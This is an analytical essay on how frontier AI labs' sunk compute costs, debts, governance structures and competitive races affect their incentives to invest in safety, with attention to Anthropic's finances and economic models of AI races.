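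Trout argues that competition gives labs more reason to fix safety problems that bother customers than to prevent rare catastrophes. Customers dislike chatbots that invent facts, so a lab that fixes the problem can sell more. Preventing a rare catastrophe brings no such reliable advantage, because the research has large upfront costs, rivals can benefit from the results, and the payoff may come long after the next round of fundraising. Trout cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts thought safety research should have a higher priority. Fewer chose "much more" when the examples of safety research included everyday problems such as biased decisions, which Trout takes as a sign that catastrophic risks are especially neglected. That reading is plausible, but the survey measured experts' opinions, not labs' spending.

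The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also predicted that labs would spend too little on reducing risks, because the costs come immediately and the benefits are uncertain. It based this mostly on economic theory and evidence from other fields, and noted that nobody had directly studied safety investment in the AI market.

Debt overhang arises only when there is a real chance of default, so a lab with a lot of cash mostly avoids it. Creditors can also help solve it by paying for part of the work. In the example, they would gain 15 on average from the security work, so they could pay a third of its cost and still profit, and the owners would be better off too. Thousands of bondholders would struggle to arrange such a bargain, but a frontier lab owes most of its money to a handful of suppliers. Google and Amazon also own shares in Anthropic, so they would benefit from better security both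 as owners and as suppliers waiting to be paid. They have much less reason to pay for research whose benefits go to the public.

### Escalation of commitment

The argument so far assumes that executives calculate correctly on behalf of the owners, and it locates the problem in who bears the losses. Executives can also make mistakes, such as escalation of commitment, the tendency to invest more in a failing course of action because of what one has already invested.

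Barry Staw tested this in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). Business students played a financial executive who had to give $10 million of research money to one of a company's two divisions. They then saw figures showing that the division had since done well or badly, and split another $20 million between the two. Other students made only the second decision, after reading that someone else had made the first. Students who had picked a division themselves and then saw it do badly gave it about $13 million of the new money, compared with an average of around $9 million in the other groups.

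In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer asked people to imagine running a company that had spent $10 million developing a plane that radar couldn't detect. With the project 90% complete, a rival started selling a better plane. Of 48 people, 41 said they would spend the last tenth of the budget to finish theirs. When Arkes and Blumer described a similar choice without the earlier spending, only 10 of 60 people said they would invest.

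Arkes and Blumer also tested real rather than imaginary choices in an experiment at Ohio University's theatre, where they gave randomly chosen buyers a discount on the same season tickets. People who paid full price went to 4.11 plays on average in the first half of the season, and people with discounts went to about 3.3, according to Leadership IQ's *The Sunk Cost Fallacy*.

Later studies mostly support the sunk-cost effect. Dustin Sleesman and colleagues combined decades of research in *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (2012) and found that people tended to persist more when they had sunk more and when they were responsible for the original decision. But Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020), in *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, gave participants an initial investment, then let them choose whether to continue, and found no standard sunk-cost bias. The effect evidently depends on the situation,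 so we can't infer from laboratory results how large it would be in a company's boardroom.

Guenzel (2025), in *In Too Deep*, studied the sunk cost effect in real companies by looking at mergers in which the buyer agreed to pay with a fixed number of its own shares. If the stock market rises between the agreement and the completion of such a deal, the buyer ends up paying more, for reasons unrelated to the quality of the purchase. A rational buyer would ignore this difference when later deciding whether to sell the business. But buyers three-quarters of the way up the range of these cost changes were 8% to 9% less likely to sell than buyers a quarter of the way up. The effect was concentrated in the years when the chief executive who had made the purchase was still in charge.

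This last result complicates the view that founder control is a safeguard. Founders who can't be voted out can resist shareholders who want a premature launch, but they also signed the compute contracts, and someone with no stake in those decisions is unlikely to replace them. An Anthropic or OpenAI chief executive who doubted the value of a giant training run would have to publicly question their own judgment.

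Even so, these studies are very indirect evidence about AI safety. They show people continuing to invest, not cutting corners on testing. An executive who is too attached to a model might spend another three months making it safe just as readily as release it early. Escalation is also mainly a response to disappointment, whereas the frontier labs' revenue has been growing very quickly. The studies bear most directly on decisions to cancel, such as whether to abandon a $900 million model after testers find a flaw that nobody knows how to fix. An executive attached to that model would be tempted to believe that the flaw wasn't so bad.

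### Bills that depend on growth

The most direct argument is that a company that needs rapid growth will find every delay more painful, even if its executives are rational and it never defaults. Anthropic told investors that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. According to Kahn, about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and the company expects its growth rate to decline over time. It therefore has to keep giving customers reasons to use more. Anthropic has also acknowledged that delaying, restricting or withholding a model for safety reasons could hurt its competitive position and customer relationships, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

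Growth pressure can weaken safety without anyone breaking a promise. A lab might set a launch date first and fit the testing into the time available, hesitate to cut off lucrative customers who break its rules, or give safety researchers fewer chips.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models this last choice. A lab divides a committed stock of compute among customers, safety research and capability research, which makes models more powerful. Any extra compute for safety has to come from the other two uses. A lab with large commitments has reason to protect both, because customers provide its current revenue and better models are expected to provide its future revenue. Gan calculates that moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in a pessimistic case and from 25% to 14% in a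 more optimistic one. These figures depend heavily on assumptions about how much safety research achieves, and nobody knows whether real research would achieve as much. If it would, a lab that kept this compute for customers would be forgoing a large reduction in risk.

Anthropic's plans contain an even sharper conflict. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that the core of the business is having AI build better AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported that the company has since told investors it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. So the capability that Anthropic says it needs to compete also brings extra safety requirements, and the company would be under the most financial pressure when its policy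 called for the most care.

Anthropic needs to grow over several years to pay for its contracts, but it doesn't need to release any particular model in any particular month. If its revenue stayed at the level of the third quarter of 2026, it would take in about $288 billion by the end of 2030. That is $163 billion less than the commitments due by then, even before paying salaries. Its roughly $250 billion in cash would cover that gap, but most of the cash would be gone. Mowshowitz also points out that the business generated $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of the year.

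Founder control may hold off shareholders who are disappointed by slow growth, but it does not reduce the company's bills. The company could afford to hold back one dangerous model for several months, but years of slower growth would be much harder to afford because its payments will average about $117 billion a year from late 2027 through 2030, up from about $71 billion in the year before.

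## The case that sunk capital strengthens safety

A company close to default may gamble because its owners have little left to lose, and the same reasoning suggests that the owners of a very profitable company will be careful. They would be protecting what economists call franchise value, which is the present value of the future profits the company would lose if regulators closed it or a scandal drove its customers away.

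### Profits still to come

Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, tried to explain why American banks got into serious trouble in the early 1980s and not sooner. For about fifty years the government had insured deposits at a fixed rate, which gave banks a reason to gamble because riskier loans didn't raise their premiums. But a bank that failed would lose its charter, or licence to operate, which was very valuable while regulation kept competitors away. Keeley argued that growing competition made charters less valuable and that banks responded by taking more risk. Keeley's working paper tested this on 85 large banking companies between 1970 and 1986. The banks that investors valued most highly relative to their assets held more capital and paid less interest on uninsured borrowing, which suggests that lenders thought them safer. Other researchers who looked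 for the same link have had mixed results.

Suppose a precaution costs 1 and cuts a company's chance of ruin by one percentage point. If the business is worth 100, the precaution saves the owners 1 on average, so they break even. They gain only if the business is worth more than 100. More generally, they gain when *dV* is greater than *c*, where *V* is the value of the business, *d* is the reduction in the chance of ruin and *c* is the cost of the precaution.

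Past spending doesn't appear in that formula. A company that has spent 500 and expects future profits worth 50 will refuse the precaution, while a company that has spent 20 and expects profits worth 300 will pay for it. So huge sunk costs give a lab with poor prospects no extra reason to be careful.

Past spending can raise *V* by leaving the company with an asset that earns money. Take the $10 billion data centre from earlier, which rents for $2.4 billion a year and costs $400 million a year to run. It only breaks even over its five-year life. But once its owner has paid for it, the owner can expect to earn $10 billion after running costs, and would lose that income if a scandal drove customers away. A lab that rents the same machines for $2.4 billion a year and earns $2.4 billion from its customers has no future profit to protect. Sunk capital therefore gives Google and Meta, which own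 their machines, a stronger reason to be careful than it gives a lab that has already committed much of its future revenue to contracts.

Even so, investors think Anthropic has a lot to lose. *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) reports that its share sale valued the company at $1.5 trillion. In the earlier example of the judgment-proof problem, the lab refused a $1 billion safeguard that would have cut the chance of catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points, because it had only $200 billion in assets to lose. If the catastrophe would destroy a business worth $1.5 trillion, the same safeguard would be worth $3 billion to the owners, so they would buy it.

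The lab's owners still wouldn't buy every safeguard the public would want. The safeguard prevents $4 billion of expected harm, so the public would benefit from it even at a cost of $3.5 billion, but the owners would refuse to pay that much. The lab's $1.5 trillion value also depends on what investors expect today. If it fell to $300 billion, the safeguard would be worth only $600 million to the owners, and they would refuse it even at the original price. Franchise value therefore gives the least protection after a bust, when the temptation to gamble is also strongest.

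A lab's large future profits are a weaker argument for delays than for filters or extra security staff. The cost of a filter is roughly fixed, but the cost of a delay rises with the value of the sales it puts off. If waiting three months forfeits 2% of a lab's future profits and cuts the chance of ruin by one percentage point, the owners lose by waiting whether the lab is worth $10 billion or $1.5 trillion. If waiting forfeits only 0.5%, they gain at either value. Whether a delay benefits the owners therefore depends on the share of future profits it forfeits, not on the lab's total value.

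### Investment as a bond

Spending that a company can't recover may also make its promises more believable. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981), by Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler, is about companies whose customers can't judge quality before they buy. Suppose customers pay a company an extra 1 a year for good quality. The company could save 5 by cheating once, but its customers would find out and leave. At an interest rate of 10%, an extra 1 a year forever is worth 10 today, so the company stays honest. If it expects to lose those customers in four years anyway, the payments are worth only about 3.2, so it gains more by cheating.

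Money sunk into a brand or a distinctive shop helps show customers that the company plans to stay. Nobody else can use these things, so the company gets its money back only through years of repeat business. The investment works like a bond that the company forfeits if it cheats.

Oliver Williamson made a similar argument in *Credible Commitments* (1983), comparing specialised investments to the hostages rulers once exchanged to guarantee a treaty. The best hostage is something the giver values highly and the holder has no use for, because the holder then has no reason to seize it.

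AI chips are rather poor collateral for a lab's safety promises. If the lab disgraced itself, the chips would still have value because a rival could run its own models on them. The public, to whom the lab made the promises, also has no right to take the chips if the lab breaks its word. A lab's reputation and its employees' shares are better collateral, but they work only if outsiders notice a broken promise, and customers may never learn that the lab cut a test short.

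A company as rich as Alphabet has another reason to be careful, because it would have to pay most damages awards in full. Wealthy backers don't provide the same reassurance, because if Anthropic caused a catastrophe, Google and Amazon would ordinarily lose only their investments and any money Anthropic owed them, unless a court found that they had done something wrong themselves.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

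The American nuclear industry is the best-known example of companies with large sunk investments working together to improve safety. Owners can't move a nuclear plant or sell its reactor for another use. By 1979 American utilities had dozens of reactors running and many more under construction.

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the reactor's core melted. Little radiation got out, but the owner lost a reactor that had been in commercial service for three months, and the clean-up cost about $1 billion. A similar valve had stuck open in 1977 at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. The staff there dealt with it, but the operators at Three Mile Island never learned of the incident.

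The accident caused a crisis of confidence that threatened the whole industry's existence, as Rees (1994) describes in *Hostages of Each Other*. A well-run utility could lose its investment because a badly run one elsewhere had frightened the public. The law also required every reactor owner to help pay for another owner's accident if the damages exceeded that owner's insurance.

The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of 1979, and every company with a nuclear plant joined. Roughly every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other utilities. It grades the plants and shares the grades with the industry's chief executives but not with the public, so an executive with a poor plant has to face the people whose businesses that plant endangers. The utilities' mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers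 the grades when it sets premiums, so a poor grade can also cost a utility money.

Rees interviewed well over a hundred people, found that safety practices before the accident had been appalling, and credits INPO with much of the improvement. The industry did become more reliable. The average reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year in 1980 and fewer than twice a year by the early 1990s. But it is hard to say how much INPO contributed, because every utility joined, leaving no comparison group, and the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its rules at the same time. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* instead traces the industry's safety culture to protesters who opposed new plants and learned enough engineering and law to find the plants' faults. It argues that Congress weakened enforcement in the 1990s.

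INPO also seems to have needed the regulator's backing. It had criticised the management of Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission learned that operators were sleeping on duty and closed the plant. INPO then took its criticisms to the owner's board, and senior executives left.

Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) gives cleaner evidence about how the profit motive affects safety. Utilities with regulated prices sold about half of America's reactors to companies that earned the market price for electricity. Safety did not get worse after the sales, despite some policymakers' fears that the new owners would neglect it, and by some measures it improved. A closed reactor earns nothing, so an owner who keeps the profits has good reason to avoid faults that would close it. Hausman's safety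 measures mostly track fairly common problems, though, because meltdowns are too rare to compare.

The risk of losing a valuable plant doesn't always make its owner careful. In late 2001 regulators wanted the Davis-Besse nuclear plant to shut down by the end of the year so that inspectors could look for cracks, but the owner persuaded them to wait until February. Workers then discovered that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the cooling water.

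AI labs would find it harder to create a body like INPO than the utilities did. Most utilities in 1979 had local monopolies, so they could share lessons without losing customers to one another, and they could usually recover the cost of safety work through regulated prices. AI labs compete for the same customers and guard their methods. Nuclear inspectors also knew fairly well what a safe plant looked like, while AI researchers still disagree about which safeguards work. And the utilities acted only after an accident, which frightened the public but killed no one, whereas the first serious AI accident might be much worse.

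Labs share some of the utilities' exposure, since a catastrophe caused by one developer's model could lead to strict rules or a ban for all of them. But a lab might also expect to gain if the catastrophe ruined only its rival, whereas a utility in Ohio could not win Pennsylvania's customers when Three Mile Island closed.

### Customers, recruits and investors

Businesses that build products on a model want it to be reliable, and many of Anthropic's customers can leave with little notice, so carelessness would lose it business. According to the analysis published by Morningstar, safety is central to Anthropic's brand, so a safety failure could damage trust in it more than in a company that had promised less. The same analysis advises investors to watch whether stronger safeguards slow down releases or limit what Anthropic earns from its best models. Investors may therefore want Anthropic to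 have a reputation for safety and still object to safeguards that delay releases or reduce earnings.

But as Trout argued, customers mostly reward safety they can use. A bank gains little from a filter that stops a stranger from designing a weapon, and it may be annoyed if the filter blocks its own harmless requests. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* similarly argues that customers, workers and suppliers can bargain over a company's effects on them, but the general public cannot because it has no contract with the company. Anthropic gave this as a reason to change its governance.

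Recruits may care more than customers about catastrophic risks. Amodei describes a "race to the top," in which a lab can show that responsible practices are possible and then rely on competition to spread them. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Amodei says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Amodei reports a similar but less consistent effect among customers and in the media.

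Sunk capital matters here because a lab needs a great deal of compute to build models that rivals and recruits take seriously. Amodei acknowledges that the race to the top works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Any lab could use this argument to justify spending more, whether or not it then set a good example.

The evidence comes mainly from the head of a company that benefits from this account, though the mechanism is plausible. Skilled researchers are scarce, and a rival can copy a published risk report or testing method fairly easily, but it will be much less keen to copy a practice that would delay it by months. In Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the company will accept outside evaluators on its own, but the rest of its plan for slowing down has to apply to the whole industry. Anthropic has since delayed a training run unilaterally,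 so it will accept some delay on its own. Recruits may admire that decision, but rivals won't necessarily imitate it.

Once a company lists its shares in the United States, it has to publish audited accounts and describe the important risks to its business, and investors can sue if it misleads them. If Anthropic told investors that it was following its safety policy while secretly ignoring it, it could face a lawsuit as well as bad publicity. Private companies disclose much less. Ellen Aprill, a law professor discussing OpenAI in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), said it is hard to judge how well a company is run when it doesn't have to make much public.

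But these duties protect investors. A company can warn them about a danger and then keep creating it, and it can satisfy many of the rules with broad warnings that give the public little information. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic's prospectus mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down how much the company would sacrifice for safety. A lab has some reason to sound less cautious than it is, both to attract investors and to limit the number of promises it could break.

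### Anthropic's defences against shareholder pressure

The franchise value argument relies on owners protecting their own money. Anthropic designed its governance on nearly the opposite assumption, that shareholders' interests can conflict with the public's and that someone else should be able to overrule them. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which has a legal duty to balance profit against a public purpose. The company explained that this status lets directors weigh the public interest but does not make them answerable to the public. It added the Long-Term Benefit Trust to give directors a reason to weigh that interest.

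Anthropic's share structure separates control from ownership (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, 2026; Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026).

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
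| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

This does a lot to protect the company from impatient investors. The suppliers that have put billions into Anthropic can't ordinarily use their shares to vote for a faster launch, and issuing more stock to pay for compute doesn't dilute the founders' votes. The founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their stakes. Lichtenberg puts each founder's holding at about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price, so each would still have about $4 billion in the company after the gifts.

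The trust has no expiry date, but the founders' special share of the votes can end. If most of the founders can't agree, that share is split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, and it disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), the board will then divide into three groups serving three-year terms, so that a hostile investor couldn't replace all the directors at once.

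The trust has limited direct control over safety. It elects four of the seven directors, but *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus gives it no authority over daily management or strategy. Its say over some risky releases comes from a safety policy that the board can amend. Mowshowitz considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. In October it had an empty seat, so a great deal depended on the judgment of four trustees: a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist.

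It is hard to establish who could overrule the trustees. In 2023 Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who helped design the trust, explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that a large enough majority of stockholders could change it without the trustees' consent, which they called a failsafe to protect stockholders. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* later found that changing the trust's rights in the company charter could take either 85% of the general vote or large majorities of several groups of shareholders, and also needed three-quarters of the board. Directors chosen by the trust could therefore have blocked such a change once they held a majority. But the trust also had its own agreement, which was not public. Shortly before the prospectus appeared, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found nothing in the latest charter that let other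 shareholders override the trust, and inferred that any such power must lie in that agreement.

Mowshowitz argues that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. If he is right, this is much safer than outside investors having that power, provided the founders and employees put the mission first. But many employees own stock, and a long delay could cost them a lot of money.

OpenAI's experience shows how much influence employees can have. Its board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and reinstated him four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. Directors with the legal power to act may therefore be unable to enforce a decision that both staff and investors oppose. The episode didn't test whether a board could stop a dangerous model, because an independent review, as Stokel-Walker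 notes, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than a dispute about safety.

OpenAI has since strengthened its formal controls. Its nonprofit foundation owns 26% of the business but can appoint and remove every company director. The foundation's safety committee can also halt a release even if the model meets the company's own thresholds. The committee's chair sits only on the foundation's board, but many of the foundation's other directors also sit on the company's. Aprill worries that for people on both boards "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

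## The case that rivalry matters more than money already spent

The arguments about gambling and franchise value both depend on the claim that a lab's finances affect how careful it is. But a lab would fear losing customers, staff and influence to a competitor even if someone else had paid for all its chips. If that fear is strong enough, labs will rush regardless of how much they owe.

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered "I think so" to a question about whether he would support a pause that all his competitors were sure to join. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, take this to mean that each company would like to slow down, but only if its rivals do. Google could pay for chips out of its advertising profits, while Anthropic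 relied on investors. Their leaders still gave much the same answer, which counts in favour of the rivalry view, although an executive gives up nothing by making a conditional promise to pause.

The labs are also close in capability. In an essay that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, he argues, authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Anyone who believes that has a reason to keep developing AI regardless of the rent owed on compute.

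Competition between states doesn't have to lead to a race, though. Lifland and his colleagues want American companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the government seeks a deal with China, and to resume, slowly, only if the talks fail. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) criticises the assumption that countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. It argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. But if a lab's leaders think a race is unavoidable, paying off the lab's debts would do little to change their minds.

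### A race without money

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an AI race in which money plays no part. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

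A team scores 1 if it builds a safe AI, 1 − *e* if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* stands for "enmity", or how much the team minds losing.

Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*, raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more than losing, so it gains *εse*/*μ* on average. But if it wins, which happens one time in *n* with *n* equal teams, its AI is more likely to cause a disaster, and that costs it *ε*/*n*. The teams keep cutting safety until the gain and the cost are equal:

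*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams take full precautions. With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and run a 50% risk of disaster, while five teams run an 80% risk. If the teams minded losing only half as much (*e* = 0.5), two teams would run no risk and five would run a 60% risk.

So a race can be very dangerous without any debts or sunk costs. Money could still make it worse by raising *e*. A lab that would go bankrupt if a rival won has more to fear from losing than a company with other businesses. Google's shares in Anthropic should lower *e* for Google, because it would get some of the profits if Anthropic won.

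Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. If both teams in the two-team example knew each other's capabilities, the risk would rise from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a close rival would cut its precautions to stay ahead. Later modelling described in *Information in risky technology races* suggests that public knowledge of capabilities helps, at least in the early and uncertain stages. The paper also warns against relying too much on any single model.

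### When rivals can respond to each other

The teams in Armstrong's model choose their precautions once, but real labs can watch each other and adjust. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any time, from a complete stop up to a maximum. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction, *g*, of that maximum. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, a disaster could end both firms' profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate, *β*. Development costs nothing in the model, so the need to pay for chips cannot be why the firms race.

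Suppose that a year of progress at full speed raises a firm's profits by 20%, that a year of its rival's progress lowers them by 10%, and that safety advances at half the maximum speed. Suppose also that the risk of disaster is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety. The result depends on the size of that risk.

| Risk of disaster while ahead of safety | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | They race, and can't sustain a slowdown |
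| Between 5% and 10% a year | They may race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 10% a year | They can sustain pacing, and constant racing is no longer stable |

The 5% comes from (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the extra profit growth that both firms get by racing together instead of keeping pace with safety. If the risk is lower than that, racing is more profitable for both. The 10% comes from (1 − *g*)*α*, the extra growth a firm gets from its own faster progress when its rival races regardless. If the risk is between 5% and 10%, both firms would be better off pacing, but a firm that slows down alone may lose its lead.

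Finance could matter most in this middle range. A lab that badly needs revenue this year is like a firm that discounts the future heavily. Fudenberg and Koh show that such impatience makes firms more inclined to race if the danger grows as capability gets further ahead of safety. The firms in their model also care only about their own profits. A lab that cared about the harm to everyone else would be more willing to slow down.

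*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. In its model, the fear of coming second keeps the players racing however large the catastrophe might be, because a disaster that would hit everyone is a weak reason to hold back if a rival will cause it anyway. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms have more reason for restraint because only the most advanced system creates danger. The leader therefore reduces the risk as soon as it slows down, at least until its rival catches up.

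Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress, because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the labs, such as METR's, could help rivals notice sooner. This point seems more relevant to today's labs than Armstrong's warning about information, because the teams in his model set their precautions only once and couldn't reward a rival's restraint by slowing down themselves.

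### How much of the hurry is rivalry?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to quantify the effect of competition. In the competitive scenario, three labs each devote half their compute to capability research. They take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% risk of catastrophe along the way. If a common rule set the same research share for all three labs to maximise their combined profits, that progress would take 69 months and the risk would be 6%.

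One lab acting alone achieves much less than the common rule. If it cut its research to the level the rule sets, the other two would reduce theirs only from 50% to 35% of compute, and the risk would still be 57%.

Gan also calculates how much safety a lab would demand in return for waiting. He measures danger by cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly rates of catastrophe. A racing lab accepts one more month of delay only if it cuts cumulative hazard by at least 0.083, while the common rule requires a cut of 0.0025. Labs prefer earlier profits, and each counts only a third of the danger it creates, but these two factors together explain only 0.0075 of the 0.083. Gan attributes the rest to the contest for commercial leadership.

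But Gan assumes that racing labs put half their compute into research, then sets the strength of the contest to produce that share. Anything else that makes labs hurry, including their compute bills, would so appear in the model as rivalry. Gan also discounts future profits at 3% a year. If the labs' investors demanded 15%, impatience and shared risk would account for 0.0375 in the same formula, nearly half the total. The model therefore gives a good idea of how much one lab's restraint can achieve, but it can't establish that rivalry matters more than money.

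### What a six-week delay costs

Anthropic had $70.7 billion due in the year after September 2026, or about $8.2 billion every six weeks if the payments are spread evenly. It owes that money whether or not a training run starts, so the $8.2 billion is not the cost of delaying a run by six weeks.

The real cost of a delay is:

lost profit and market position + ageing of the chips − value of the chips' other uses

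The chips' ageing during a six-week delay counts as a loss because the training run still has to happen later, leaving the lab six fewer weeks to use them for other work before they become obsolete. A lab that rents its chips similarly loses six weeks of its lease.

Suppose a lab owns $10 billion of chips that last five years, and it delays a launch by six weeks. Six weeks of the chips' life is worth about $230 million, and the later launch costs the lab another $400 million in lost sales and customers. If the chips stand idle, the delay costs $630 million. If the lab uses them to serve existing customers and earns $300 million after running costs, the delay costs $330 million. If it has a long queue of customers and can earn $700 million, it gains about $70 million by waiting.

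Outsiders can't do this calculation for Anthropic, but they can put a rough limit on the wasted capacity. Research compute cost the company $9.7 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $2.2 billion every six weeks. At that rate, even switching off all its research chips would have wasted far less than $8.2 billion of capacity, and pretraining uses only some of those chips. Its compute spending has grown since, but research has also continued during the delay.

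The lost market position is harder to price. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, whereas Lifland estimated that dangerous capabilities would arrive only two or three days later. Both could be right, because the next model may launch weeks late while researchers use the same chips to make other progress.

Lifland expects a larger effect from a waiting period, during which a lab can't use a new frontier model to help with its AI research. If Anthropic kept to its experimental 14-day wait throughout the period when AI is taking over AI research, he estimates that this would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A lab can use idle chips for other research, but extra chips are a poor substitute for a better model that its researchers aren't allowed to use.

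How a lab redeploys its chips during a delay therefore affects both how much safety the delay adds and how much the lab gives up. A lab that moves its training chips to other capability research loses little money, but it doesn't slow down much either. If it moves them to safety research, it may fall further behind rivals but gain more safety.

### Which compute should go to safety?

In Gan's model, a lab divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research, and redeployment would shift compute among these uses. In its prospectus, Anthropic described its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and said that demand had historically exceeded capacity, so the company could probably find customers for spare chips. But it also warned that leased or dedicated infrastructure might prove poorly suited to its needs.

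Gan asks whether extra compute for safety should come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers worsens their service now but doesn't change the pace of progress. Each percentage point of compute taken from capability research slows progress by about 0.11 months, which gives safety researchers more time before each advance. In Gan's main example, this makes compute taken from capability research 25% more effective at reducing hazard than compute taken from customers.

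But slowing research also makes customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will release when it ends. If customers could use nearly all of those chips, they would lose a lot by waiting, and taking the safety compute from them now would do less harm. Otherwise, slowing research would do less harm. The two options do equal harm when customers could use 63.5% of the lab's compute after capability research ends.

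That threshold assumes that capability research starts with 50% of compute, customers with 45% and safety with 5%. Gan finds that if research takes more than 64%, slowing it is cheaper regardless of how much compute customers could use. At least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, and Gan concludes that extra safety compute should come from capability research. But the 73% includes free users and internal use, so research's share may be below 64%.

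Gan is also describing the best choice for a regulator who wants to reduce risk, but a lab has different incentives. Rivalry gives it a reason to protect capability research, and its bills give it a reason to protect paying customers, so safety research could lose out to both.

Contracts a lab has already signed for compute can make slowing down easier. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months regardless of what the lab does, so a lab that slows its research has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages. Under this assumption, halving the research share delays the end of an 18-month period by 4.1 months, compared with 7.5 months if compute didn't grow. The shorter delay is less reassuring if the lab's rivals also have chips on order.

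The model's catastrophe figures, including the fall from 75% to 51% when customers give up compute for safety, are much less reliable than its logic because they depend on inputs nobody has measured. The 75% comes from an AI Futures Project scenario, as does a 40% risk under strict safety rules. Gan treats the 40% as the result of a twelve-month pause at the start and uses it to set how productive safety research is. He also assumes that half of normal safety learning needs no dedicated compute, that three-quarters of the danger falls in the second half of the capability gains, and that the danger ends once AI surpasses human scientists.

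### Sunk capacity as part of the race

Companies can invest in order to compete, although the rivalry view treats competition and sunk capital as separate causes. In *Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing* (1977), Michael Spence argued that an established firm might build excess capacity so that it could threaten to flood the market if a rival entered. In *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (1980), Avinash Dixit pointed out that the rival might not believe this threat, because carrying it out might hurt the established firm too. Investment deters a rival only if it changes what the established firm would want to do after the rival enters.

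Suppose each unit of AI service costs 30 for chips and 10 to run, and the price would fall to 25 if a second company entered the market. A company that has already bought its chips would keep selling, because 25 is more than the running cost of 10. A newcomer would have to cover the full 40, so it stays out. The first company follows the textbook rule of ignoring sunk costs in later decisions, so the newcomer expects it to keep competing at the lower price.

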